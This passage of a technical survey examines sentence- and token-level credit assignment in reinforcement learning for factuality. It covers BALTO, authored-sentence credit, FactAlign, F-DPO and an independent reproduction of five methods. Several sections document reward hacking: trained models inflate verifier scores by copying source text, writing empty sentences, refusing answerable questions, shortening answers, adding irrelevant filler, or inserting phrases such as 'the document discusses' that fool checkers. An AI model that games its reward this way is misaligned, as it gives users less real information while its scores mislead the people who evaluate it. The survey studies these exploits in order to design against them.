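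Li and colleagues also point out that the theorem covers only the variation among answers with the same labels, not the total variance, and that it leaves out clipping and the division by the number of tokens. Low variance is not a benefit in itself, since dividing all of GRPO's advantages by ten would cut the variance to a hundredth without making the credit any more accurate. BALTO's average gradient on one dataset was 0.020, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for response-level methods, but part of that difference comes from BALTO's many small and zero advantages.

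A second theorem shows that GRPO's penalty for a hallucinated answer grows without limit as such answers become rare. In practice, the group size limits the penalty. For example, a single hallucinated answer in a group of eight has an advantage of −2.65. The more important half of the theorem covers groups in which every answer contains a hallucination. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward then provides no learning signal, while BALTO can still correct each error.

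### BALTO's results

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on three datasets of questions with source documents. Each cell in the table gives faithfulness, informativeness and their product, the Q-Score.

| Model and training | FinLLM-Eval | RAGTruth | ConFiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B**, untrained | 34.6 / – / 34.6 | 40.4 / – / 40.4 | 68.2 / – / 68.2 |
| GRPO, pass or fail | 90.2 / 39.1 / 35.3 | 89.8 / 55.6 / 49.9 | 92.8 / 93.5 / 86.8 |
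| GRPO, share of correct claims | 91.7 / 51.1 / 46.9 | 92.0 / 73.8 / 67.9 | 94.5 / 95.2 / 90.0 |
| FSPO | 59.4 / 82.0 / 48.7 | 73.1 / 84.9 / 62.1 | 94.8 / 97.3 / 92.2 |
| BALTO | 92.5 / 57.9 / 53.6 | 98.4 / 71.1 / 70.0 | 97.5 / 96.2 / 93.8 |
| **Qwen3-4B**, untrained | 57.1 / – / 57.1 | 62.2 / – / 62.2 | 80.3 / – / 80.3 |
| GRPO, pass or fail | 82.0 / 23.3 / 19.1 | 89.8 / 21.3 / 19.1 | 97.8 / 96.3 / 94.2 |
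| GRPO, share of correct claims | 78.2 / 43.6 / 34.1 | 93.1 / 50.9 / 47.4 | 88.0 / 92.8 / 81.7 |
| FSPO | 77.4 / 42.9 / 33.2 | 87.3 / 57.3 / 50.0 | 95.8 / 98.5 / 94.4 |
| BALTO | 88.7 / 42.1 / 37.3 | 94.0 / 56.7 / 53.3 | 99.0 / 96.2 / 95.2 |

BALTO had the highest faithfulness in all six cases, and again with Llama-3.1-8B on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. It led GRPO rewarded by the share of correct claims, which uses the same verifier, by 0.8 to 11 points. DPO did much worse than any of the reinforcement learning methods. With Qwen3-8B, only 41.4% of its answers to the financial questions were free of hallucinations.

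On those questions, only 57.9% of answers from Qwen3-8B trained with BALTO had at least as many claims as the untrained model's. With Qwen3-4B, the untrained model had a higher Q-Score than the BALTO-trained model on two of the three datasets, scoring 62.2 against 53.3 on RAGTruth and 57.1 against 37.3 on FinLLM-Eval.

These figures make the loss of information look worse than it probably is. An answer with 19 claims counts as a failure if the untrained model wrote 20. If both answers were sampled from the same model, the second would have at least as many claims as the first only slightly more than half the time, unless ties were common. A score of 57.9% could therefore mean that answers contain about as many claims as before. The untrained model scores 100% because its own answers are the standard. The 42.1% for Qwen3-4B does suggest that BALTO's answers became less detailed, and the 21.3%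 for pass-or-fail GRPO suggests a much larger loss.

The same verifier supplied the training labels and graded the answers' faithfulness, but two other checks also favour BALTO. BALTO's answers won more often than those of the other reinforcement learning methods in 11 of 12 comparisons judged by DeepSeek-V3.2. The exception was Qwen3-4B on FinLLM-Eval, where GRPO's answers won 57.7% of the time. On MT-RAG, a set of conversations with reference answers, BALTO's word overlap with the references was 40.4%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO and 36.3% before training.

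All of these results measure whether answers are faithful to the documents a model is given, rather than whether they are true. ConFiQA's documents deliberately contradict real-world facts, so a model scores well by repeating what it reads. Nobody has tested BALTO on answers from memory. Amatya and colleagues did not include any of this section's methods in their reproduction study.

### How much credit true statements should get

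Li and colleagues also varied the positive credit while keeping the penalty at −1. The second column below shows the result of each rule for the example with 3 wrong and 60 supported tokens. The other columns show faithfulness and informativeness for Qwen3-8B.

| Credit per supported token | Total in the example | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 91.3 / 92.2 | 86.0 / 64.0 | 78.2 / 36.1 |
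| Half of BALTO's | 1.5 | | | 87.5 / 43.4 |
| BALTO's, $N^-/N^+$ | 3 | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |
| Twice BALTO's | 6 | | | 90.2 / 54.1 |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 18 | 84.0 / 93.2 | 56.0 / 81.3 | 40.6 / 62.4 |
| Fixed at 1 | 60 | 76.3 / 90.2 | 72.2 / 89.8 | 49.6 / 77.4 |

Answers were less faithful and less informative without positive credit. A penalty lowers the probability of the text it applies to, but that probability can shift to another wrong number or to saying less.

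Too much credit did more damage. With a fixed credit of 1, the 60 supported tokens outweigh the 3 wrong ones by 20 to 1. FSPO has the same ratio in this example, and its results on FinLLM-Eval (59.4 / 82.0) were similar to those with a fixed credit of 1. A fixed credit of 0.3 should have done less harm than 1, but faithfulness was even lower on two of the three datasets, so the ratio alone can't explain the results.

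The positive and negative totals may not need to balance exactly. Doubling BALTO's credit lowered faithfulness by only 2.3 points, so a developer may mainly need to keep the positive total from greatly exceeding the negative one.

### Comparing tokens and sentences across the group

Another way to achieve a balance is to compare each token's reward with the rewards of all the other tokens in the group. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics. Each token starts with a reward of 2 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. A token loses 1 if a larger language model judges its step wrong. CAPO then subtracts the average reward of all the tokens in the group from each token's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards.

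If every solution in a group is correct and 5% of the tokens belong to wrong steps, the average reward is 1.95. Tokens in sound steps then get an advantage of about +0.23 and tokens in wrong steps about −4.36. These advantages sum to zero over the whole group, not within each answer as in BALTO. A solution without errors therefore still gets a positive advantage, which shrinks as errors become rarer. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.8% on four maths tests with CAPO, compared with 31.2% with GRPO.

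Pham and colleagues apply a similar comparison to answers based on retrieved passages. Their method, authored-sentence credit, compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group and gives every token its sentence's advantage. In one of their examples, a high-scoring answer contains a copied sentence, an empty one, and one that the model wrote itself and the passages support. GRPO gives all three an advantage of +0.5, while authored-sentence credit gives +1 to the third and −1 to the other two.

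## How models exploit sentence-level rewards

Once the false sentences have been found, the reward designer must still decide which of the other sentences should earn credit. Even with a perfect verifier, a model can raise its share of supported sentences by writing fewer sentences, writing emptier ones or copying them from the source. Pham and colleagues documented all three in answers based on retrieved passages. As a remedy, they proposed authored-sentence credit, which rewards only what the model writes itself. It reduced copying and made answers more informative, but a plain reward for each supported sentence led to fewer errors on three of the four models.

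### Why copying pays

A passage nearly always supports a sentence copied from it. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B answered questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and the automatic checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences the model wrote itself but only 4.2% of those it copied. In the RAGTruth answers, human annotators marked errors in 12.2% of self-written sentences and 1.9% of copied ones.

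Let $\rho$ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, and let $s_c$ and $s_a$ be the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the passages support. The share of all sentences with support is then

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

At Qwen's rates, an answer written entirely in the model's own words scores 0.85 on average, and a fully copied answer scores 0.96. Copying therefore raises the reward without making the model's own sentences more reliable.

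Checkers also seem to favour wording close to the source. Pham and colleagues sorted self-written sentences by their similarity to the nearest passage sentence. The checker accepted 91% of the most similar third and 75% of the least similar third. Rephrasing creates opportunities for mistakes, which probably explains some of this difference. But when Wu and colleagues looked at 20 sentences that their factuality reward model had misjudged, many heavily rephrased the passages.

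### Copied, empty and missing answers

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, using the share of supported sentences in each answer as the reward. They then tried two safeguards: a KL penalty, which discourages drift from the original model, and a copy penalty, which they used together with the KL penalty. The copy penalty subtracts up to 0.071 from the reward in proportion to the amount of copied text, just enough to cancel the benefit of copying.

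The table shows the results on ASQA, as percentages except for the word counts. "Empty" is the share of the model's own supported sentences that the checker also accepts when given only the question.

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty | Refusals | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
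| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Plain GRPO nearly doubled the share of copied text, and 81% of the trained model's answers contained no original sentences. The reward came close to its maximum while the answers lost much of the expected information. After training, Llama-3.1-8B's answers were about eight words long, and its most common sentences were "A film was made" and "A song was released". The checker accepted 99.8% of the model's sentences, but the answers included only 0.5% of the expected information.

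The KL penalty held copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and emptier. A different penalty strength would not have solved this, because a stronger penalty would reduce the improvement along with the exploit. With strength $\beta$, the best possible policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$. At the $\beta = 0.04$ used here, an answer with a reward of 1 gets 12 times the factor of one with a reward of 0.9, whether the extra 0.1 comes from accuracy or from copying.

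With the copy penalty added, the model refused almost two thirds of the questions. A refusal avoids the penalty because it copies nothing, and the checker apparently accepts the claim that the passages don't contain the answer, even when given only the question. On ELI5, a set of questions that ask for simple explanations, 95.4% of this model's answers were refusals and 95.2% of its supported sentences were empty. Across all the models and question sets in the study, 47% of the refusals after training with a copy penalty were to questions that the passages answered at least in part.

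### Credit only for the model's own sentences

These experiments gave one reward to the whole answer. Rewarding each sentence separately does not remove the incentive to copy, because a copied sentence is still the safest one to write. Pham and colleagues therefore changed what earns credit as well as where it goes. Their credit for sentence $s$ is

$$r_s = \mathbb{1}\big[c(s) < \tfrac12\big]\;\mathbb{1}\big[g(s, q) < \tfrac12\big]\;\varphi\big(g(s, P)\big), \qquad \varphi(p) = \max(0,\, 1 + \log_2 p).$$

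$c(s)$ is the share of the sentence's words that lie in five-word matches with the passages. $g(s,P)$ is the checker's probability that the passages $P$ support the sentence, and $g(s,q)$ is the same probability with only the question $q$ as evidence. A sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, the question alone does not, and the model did not copy it. The function $\varphi$ is zero for probabilities up to 0.5 and rises to 1 at a probability of 1. It maps 0.6 to 0.26 and 0.9 to 0.85.

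The advantage compares this credit with the credits of all the sentences in all the answers to the same question:

$$a_s = \frac{r_s - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of those credits.

Suppose the question is "What did Marie Curie discover?" and the only passage reads "Working with her husband Pierre, Marie Curie discovered the elements polonium and radium in 1898." The model samples two answers, A and B, and the checker gives every verdict with full confidence. The plain sentence reward in the table gives 1 to each supported sentence and 0 to the rest. It also compares sentences across the group.

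| Sentence | Kind | GRPO | Plain sentence reward | Authored-sentence credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Marie Curie discovered the elements polonium and radium in 1898. | copied | +1 | +0.5 | −0.82 |
| A: Marie Curie made a discovery. | empty | +1 | +0.5 | −0.82 |
| A: Her husband Pierre helped her find both elements. | grounded | +1 | +0.5 | +1.22 |
| B: She found polonium and radium together with Pierre. | grounded | −1 | +0.5 | +1.22 |
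| B: The discovery made her rich. | unsupported | −1 | −2 | −0.82 |

GRPO makes the empty sentence more likely and the grounded sentence in answer B less likely, because all of answer A's sentences are supported but only half of B's are. The plain sentence reward corrects the error in B, but it raises the copied and empty sentences as much as the grounded ones. Authored-sentence credit raises only the two grounded sentences.

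The rule also penalises the copied sentence as heavily as the false one, even though the copied sentence answers the question most directly. That makes the rule a poor choice for applications such as legal research, where users may want exact quotations.

### Results on four models

Pham and colleagues trained four models on ASQA and RAGTruth, then tested each on those two sets and three others, for 20 combinations of model and question set. Gemma-4-31B, which was not used in training, judged whether the passages supported each self-written sentence. Authored-sentence credit reduced the share of unsupported self-written sentences by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported ones per answer by 46%. The other methods reduced the unsupported share by 31% to 36%, so the methods differed more in how much the models still wrote themselves.

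Each cell below gives the average over the five question sets for the untrained model, the plain sentence reward and authored-sentence credit.

| Model | Own sentences without support | Own supported sentences per answer | Copied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% / 3.1% / 2.9% | 2.2 / 2.2 / 3.0 | 28% / 31% / 22% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% / 4.5% / 5.4% | 2.2 / 2.4 / 3.0 | 30% / 33% / 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% / 10.7% / 10.9% | 1.1 / 1.0 / 1.6 | 38% / 43% / 25% |
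| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% / 14.7% / 16.1% | 0.9 / 0.9 / 1.6 | 40% / 50% / 25% |

Despite the additional sentences, the number of unsupported self-written sentences per answer fell in 16 of the 20 combinations.

Human annotators confirmed the improvement but found it smaller than Gemma did. They checked one self-written sentence from each of 500 ELI5 answers by Llama-3.1-8B, 250 from before training and 250 from after, without knowing which were which. The share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%, a reduction of 25%. Based on Gemma's verdicts, the reduction for the same model and question set was 38%.

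### How well the plain sentence reward did

The plain sentence reward had a lower average error rate than authored-sentence credit on three of the four models. The difference is negligible on Llama-3.1-8B but looks real on Qwen3.5-4B, since all three training runs with authored-sentence credit produced more errors than the single run with the plain reward.

The Curie example suggests that this happens because the plain reward puts all of its negative credit on unsupported sentences, while authored-sentence credit spreads it over copied and empty ones too. Consistent with this, removing only the copy test from the rule lowered the average error rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 2.9% to 2.5%. But without the test the model also wrote fewer supported sentences of its own, so it may simply have copied the facts it would otherwise have got wrong.

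The plain reward increased copying in every combination of model and question set, but the median increase was only 3.8 percentage points. The share of empty sentences fell slightly on all four models. Refusals were a problem mainly on Qwen3.5-9B, where they rose from 5% to 12% on average and to 28% on ELI5.

Whether authored-sentence credit ranks first depends on how much copying counts as cheating. Pham and colleagues exclude a result from their ranking if copying, emptiness or refusals rise by more than three points, or if answers become much shorter. Under this rule, authored-sentence credit has the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations. It has the lowest rate in 15 if the limit is raised to five points, and in eight if it is raised to ten.

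Two language models that compared whole answers preferred authored-sentence credit to the plain reward in only 51.5% and 51.1% of cases, counting a tie as half. Human annotators compared answers from authored-sentence credit with the untrained model's in 75 pairs. They preferred authored-sentence credit in 22 pairs and the untrained model in 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Separating the credit rule from the finer comparison

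Authored-sentence credit differs from ordinary GRPO in two ways, and an ablation on Qwen3.5-9B separates them. It keeps the same credit rule but adds up the credits in each answer and gives every token the same answer-level advantage. Errors rose on four of the five question sets, while the model wrote slightly more supported sentences of its own. Together with the main results, this gives four combinations:

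| What earns credit | Answer-level advantage | Sentence-level advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Any supported sentence | 3.9% errors, 2.0 supported sentences | 3.1% errors, 2.2 supported sentences |
| Only grounded sentences of the model's own | 4.0% errors, 3.3 supported sentences | 2.9% errors, 3.0 supported sentences |

(Both figures refer to self-written sentences.)

On this model, at least, the finer comparison lowered the error rate by about one percentage point under either credit rule. The tests for copying and emptiness barely changed the error rate, but they made the answers more informative, adding about one supported sentence to each.

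The comparison is imperfect because the ablation sums the credits, so a longer answer can get a higher reward. This probably explains some of the additional sentences. The plain answer-level reward is an average, so it doesn't create this incentive. Most of these figures also come from single training runs, and two runs of the full method differed by 0.4 points in average error rate.

Removing the rule's test for emptiness also raised the error rate on ExpertQA's specialist questions from 3.7% to 7.5%. Giving every supported sentence full credit, regardless of the checker's confidence, raised errors on all five question sets.

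### What the rule still misses

A close paraphrase counts as the model's own sentence, so a model could avoid the copy test by changing every fourth or fifth word. This did not happen much in training. In 17 of the 20 combinations, the trained model wrote fewer near-copies than the untrained one.

A more serious gap is that refusals earn no credit, so training discourages them even where refusing is right. On Qwen3.5-9B, refusals fell from 4.9% to 0.2% of responses. Gemma classified the passages as lacking the answer in 85% of the untrained models' refusals. When the trained models answered such questions anyway, Gemma usually rated the refusal better, and the answers won only 32% of the comparisons, counting ties as half.

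The rule also doesn't check whether a sentence answers the question. When asked about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, the trained Qwen3.5-4B ended its answer with the fact that jackpot winners can choose between a single payment and 30 annual ones. Amatya and colleagues and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describe the same kind of padding in models trained with rewards for whole answers.

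Nobody has tested authored-sentence credit on answers written from memory, or on models with more than 9 billion parameters. The test for emptiness could work for a biography written from memory, because a sentence such as "Marie Curie was a person" needs no evidence beyond the question. The copy test has no obvious counterpart there, because the model has no passages to copy from.

### Repetition, stock phrases and short answers

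None of the three tests compares a sentence with earlier ones, so a model could earn credit twice for the same point. When Nie and colleagues rewarded each supported sentence of a model's reasoning, the model began to write correct steps that added no information.

They responded by deducting reward for redundancy. For each sentence, a small model finds the most similar earlier one. If the similarity exceeds 0.9 and the verifier accepts the new sentence, its reward of 1 falls by 0.2 for each time the reasoning has restated the earlier sentence, so the fifth restatement receives no reward. They separately deduct reward for repeated word sequences.

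| Training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model | Answers that agree with the source | Overlap with the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.8% | 62.3% |
| Without the deduction for redundancy | 77.9% | 61.1% |
| Without the deduction for repeated words | 74.1% | 54.7% |

Literal repetition did more damage than rewording, and without the second deduction the model tended to get stuck in loops. *Core* (2024) raises the same concern about factuality metrics, since obvious or repeated true claims can inflate precision. A fixed penalty per claim, like the one Liu and Wang use to discourage low-quality claims, does not prevent this padding, because repeating a correct claim still increases the total reward as long as the penalty is smaller than the reward for that claim.

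Some phrases can raise a checker's score without stating any fact. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tested several metrics, including MiniCheck and AlignScore, on summaries. Pham and colleagues use checkers from the same families as these two. The fragment "the document discusses" scored over 0.2 points higher on its own than real summaries. Adding it to a summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting the summary's errors did. In one hand-picked example, adding it raised the score of a false claim about water from 0.005 to 0.49, just below the usual threshold of 0.5.

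This test covered only the metrics, and no model had trained against them. Scoring sentences separately would also limit the trick, because the phrase could raise a false claim's score only if both were in the same sentence. Language models prompted to act as judges were harder to fool, which is a reason to use one to check the results of training even if a smaller checker supplies the reward.

Writing less is probably the simplest exploit. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained for factual accuracy learned to give brief or uninformative answers. The researchers tried adding a bonus when a language model judged the new answer more informative than the original model's, but this did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. They suspect the judge kept preferring the shorter answers because the original model's long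 ones contained so many hallucinations. Another version of the reward directly compared the number of claims in the new answer with the number in the original model's.

### Rewarding corrections instead

Claim-level rewards do not always make answers shorter. *Features as Rewards* (2026) rewards Gemma-3-12B for how it handles individual doubtful claims after writing them. Small classifiers use the model's internal activations to flag claims that are probably false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged claim in a separate context. Other classifiers score the retractions and corrections using activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so training cannot alter those activations.

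Under this scheme, the model gets no reward for leaving a claim out of its original answer. It could still have retracted everything, because admitting uncertainty is easier than finding the right fact, so the training objective also pushed it towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

After training, the model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, and hallucinated 10% less even without corrections in the text. A language model that compared 1,000 pairs of answers chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Inserting corrections as the model wrote, and choosing the best of 32 candidates for each, reduced hallucinations by 58% in total. With corrections in the text, the model wrote somewhat more cautiously after them and made about 59 claims per answer.

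## How much of the reported gain comes from finer credit

A new factuality method usually differs from its baseline in several ways. It may use labels from a better verifier, train on different questions or answers, and assign finer credit by applying the labels to sentences instead of whole answers. When researchers changed only the last of these, the gain was usually a few points. In an independent reproduction, one sentence-level method produced a small gain in the original setting and none in a new one.

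### Labels, data and the unit of credit

Labels and data can matter more than the unit of credit. When Gu and colleagues graded Mask-DPO with ANAH-v2, the source of the labels and the choice of training answers each changed the score more than the mask did. In Huang and Chen's FactAlign experiments, removing either dataset lowered F1@100 more than removing the sentence-level term did.

The table lists comparisons on factual text in which the labels and training questions stayed the same and only the unit of credit changed. It leaves out the toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues, where the penalty for drift also changed, and FoRAG, where sentence verdicts also gave the reward model more labels.

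| Method and measure | Before training | Whole-answer credit | Finer credit | Did the grader supply the training labels? | Length, whole-answer → finer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-DPO, correct sentences | 49.2% | 68.4% | 77.5% | yes | 3.7 → 4.0 sentences |
| Mask-DPO, FActScore | 19.4% | 23.4% | 25.6% | no | 24.7 → 24.5 facts |
| FactAlign after one round, F1@100 | 61.7 | 73.1 | 77.1 | same kind of verifier | 100 → 97 claims |
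| Authored-sentence credit, unsupported share of own sentences | 4.7% | 4.0% | 2.9% | no | 3.3 → 3.0 supported own sentences |
| Plain support reward, same measure, average of four models | 13.6% | 9.0% | 8.3% | no | 61 → 76 words |
| PPO with citation rewards, average change on ten measures | 0 | +0.5 | +1.6 | same criteria | – |
| PPO with claim rewards (RLFH), Llama, FActScore | 63.9 | 64.7 | 68.6 | no | 25 → 28 claims per biography |
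| PPO with claim rewards (RLFH), Qwen, FActScore | 63.8 | 65.1 | 66.8 | no | 40 → 33 claims per biography |

(For unsupported sentences, lower is better.)

Finer credit did better in every row of the table. When the grader had not also supplied the labels, the gain was one to four points. Mask-DPO's nine-point gain is the largest, but ANAH-v2 provided both the labels and the score. Shorter answers explain little of the gains, except perhaps for Qwen with RLFH.

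The finer unit accounts for between a quarter and a third of the total improvement in Mask-DPO and FactAlign. The share reaches 83% for Llama with RLFH, mainly because the whole-answer reward produced so little improvement there, possibly because $\lambda$ was poorly chosen.

The average for the plain support reward combines results that differ in direction between models. In the experiments by Pham and colleagues, rewarding sentences separately lowered the error rate on three models, for example from 16.7% to 14.7% on Llama-3.2-3B, but raised it from 3.1% to 4.5% on Qwen3.5-4B. However, the Qwen model trained with whole-answer credit refused 44% of the questions, while the one trained with sentence credit refused 4% and wrote nearly twice as many words.

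Sentence credit also did better when two language models compared whole answers. Across the four models, those trained with whole-answer credit beat their untrained versions in about 43% of comparisons, and those trained with sentence credit did so in 48% to 49%. The training reward was almost the same for both, at 92.7 and 92.2. A finer unit of credit can therefore improve answers in ways that neither the reward nor the error rate measures.

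Most of these comparisons come from single training runs. None includes a version with randomly assigned sentence labels, so part of the gain could come from stronger or weaker updates rather than from finer credit.

Finer credit rules also don't always help. FSPO, for example, had mixed results in BALTO's tests. BALTO did better, but it is not in the table because it changed both the unit of credit and the balance between positive and negative credit.

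### An independent reproduction of five methods

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five factuality methods. Only FactAlign uses sentence-level credit. The other four are FLAME, the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and two methods designed around short questions, KnowRL and FAITH. KnowRL rewards correct answers and factual reasoning, and gives a smaller reward for declining to answer. FAITH estimates whether the model knows an answer, then adds that estimate to the prompt.

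They began by rebuilding each method in its original setting:

| Method | Training | Published result | Reproduced result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | DPO | biographies 5.6 points above ordinary alignment | 2.6 points above |
| FactAlign, released Llama-3-8B model | KTO with sentence labels | F1@100 up 7.3 points | up 2.7 points |
| KnowRL, released model | GRPO | accuracy on short questions 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
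| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | a variant of GRPO | biography precision 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH, without its retrieval step | PPO | precision up 1.2 points | up 0.3 points |

KnowRL's result reproduces only because its accuracy measure ignores refusals. The released model declined 93% of the questions, up from 10% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500. The run for *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used about a tenth of the published training steps, so its small gain is weak evidence of how well the full method works.

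FactAlign's result is better than the F1@100 figure suggests. On 190 prompts, the released model's precision rose from 67.5% to 73.0%, close to the 6.6-point gain Huang and Chen reported. It made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones. The total stayed near 46 claims per answer, whereas Huang and Chen found an increase of 9%. Answers contained about 31 supported claims against a target of 100, so low recall keeps F1@100 low, and better precision raises it only slightly. The F1@100 gain was similar, at 3.1 points, when the evidence came from Wikipedia instead of web search.

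When Amatya and colleagues retrained gemma-2b for three rounds without the general preference data, F1@100 fell by 2.64 points, from 42.8 to 40.1. Huang and Chen had also seen a slight fall without this data, which they attributed to overfitting and repetition. But in Amatya and colleagues' run, the share of answers that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%. The answers became shorter and denser in claims, and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones. The general data may do more than prevent repetition, although one run is not enough to establish this.

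### The same model and the same test

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and tested each version on two sets of short questions and two sets of prompts that call for long answers. They used VeriScore to check the long answers, which were biographies and responses to fact-seeking instructions.

VeriScore accepts any claim that the evidence supports, even if it has nothing to do with the question. Amatya and colleagues call such irrelevant claims filler. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. Nearly all the claims in this answer were true, so it received a factuality reward of 0.93 out of 1. For every method except FAITH, 36% to 46% of the biographies contained filler. FAITH's biographies were usually one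 word long.

To avoid crediting filler, a language model labeled each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt, and only relevant claims could count as supported. For the methods that produced long answers, this filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the instructions. The true effect is probably smaller, because human annotators confirmed only 55% of the filter's rejections.

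The biography results were as follows:

| Training | Claims per answer | Precision | Precision after filter | F1@20 after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 29.1 |
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 3.6 |

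Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. FAITH improved filtered precision by answering in one word, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* gained 1.7 points in filtered F1@20. The second gain was no longer significant when the recall target rose from 20 claims to 23. FactAlign's biography scores barely changed, and its recall on the fact-seeking instructions fell significantly, from 68.1% to 65.1%. No method improved significantly on the short questions, and two lost about 18 and 25 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

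The way factuality was measured affected the scores more than most of the training did. Checking the same biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points and moved FLAME and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* from below the untrained model to above it. In an earlier round of scoring, raising the recall target from five claims to 29 lowered the F1@K of the untrained model's biographies from 44.2 to 33.1. VeriScore's extraction step was also unstable, with two runs on the same answer producing identical lists of claims less than half the time.

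### What the reproduction implies about finer credit

The study compares complete methods, so it can't isolate the effect of the sentence-level term. That would have required also running FactAlign on the common benchmark with only whole-answer labels. The results show that sentence labels do not guarantee a gain, and that FactAlign had no clear advantage over methods with whole-answer credit in a setting where almost no method worked.

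The setting may be part of the reason. Amatya and colleagues trained adapters, which add a limited number of new weights and leave the original ones frozen. They also used smaller training budgets than the original papers and trained each method only once. But a 1.7-point difference on biographies was significant in their test, so they would probably have detected a gain of several points for FactAlign.

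Another check suggests that the sentence labels had some effect. Amatya and colleagues scored each trained model's answers on every method's training objective. FactAlign's answers scored slightly but significantly higher than the untrained model's on FactAlign's own objective, while FLAME's answers scored lower than the untrained model's on FLAME's objective. FactAlign therefore learned a little of what its labels rewarded, but this did not show up as better factuality on VeriScore. That suggests a mismatch between the labels and the test, which finer credit cannot fix.

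The study did not include Mask-DPO, BALTO or authored-sentence credit. Mask-DPO reported gains on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the choice of model alone does not explain why the five methods failed to improve it.

### The case for one label per answer

If whole-answer training can achieve large gains by itself, sentence labels may not be worth the trouble. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) makes this case with F-DPO, which needs only one label per answer, "factual" or "hallucinated". F-DPO starts from ordinary preference pairs and swaps the two answers if people preferred a hallucinated answer to a factual one. It then adds a margin to DPO's loss:

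$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta - \lambda d)\big)\big].$$

Here $d = 1$ if the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated, and $d = 0$ otherwise. The main experiments use $\lambda = 100$. With a typical $\beta$ of 0.1, the initial push on a pair with $d = 1$ is about twice as strong as in plain DPO. It stays close to full strength until the gap $\Delta$ approaches 100, where the push in plain DPO would be almost zero.

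On Qwen3-8B, the hallucination rate was 42.4% before training, 30.2% after plain DPO and 8.4% after F-DPO. Swapping the answers alone gave 28.0% and adding the margin alone gave 15.0%, so most of the improvement came from the margin. But Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the rate fell for four models and rose for three, including Qwen3-8B, which went from 1.7% to 3.0%.

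The fall in F-DPO's hallucination rate from 42.4% to 8.4% is not comparable with Mask-DPO's rise from 49% to 78% correct sentences. F-DPO's rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scores below 5 out of 10, without looking up any evidence. The scoring instructions reserve 8 and 9 for answers that are "mostly correct", so a biography with one wrong date would probably not count as hallucinated. Finer credit is meant to correct such isolated errors. GPT-4o-mini also labelled the training data, although its scores correlated well (0.8) with human judgements on a sample of answers.

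F-DPO and Mask-DPO are also compared with different baselines. The plain DPO baseline for F-DPO is trained on general preferences, which sometimes favour the less accurate answer, so F-DPO's gain measures the benefit of adding factuality labels. Mask-DPO's baseline already learns from answers ranked by accuracy, and the gain over it shows how much finer labels help.

A yes-or-no label also becomes less useful as answers get longer. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and errors are independent, 21% of 30-claim biographies are free of errors. If the chance is 85%, fewer than 1% are. Almost every pair would then consist of two hallucinated answers, which F-DPO would treat the same way plain DPO does. Ranking answers by their share of true claims avoids this but requires a verdict on every claim.

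Part of F-DPO's success may come from a kind of finer credit in the data. The researchers had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three factual errors. If a rewritten answer keeps most of the original wording, the pair differs mostly where the errors are, much like the corrected pairs used for image descriptions. The label still covers the whole answer, but the contrast between the two texts helps locate the errors.

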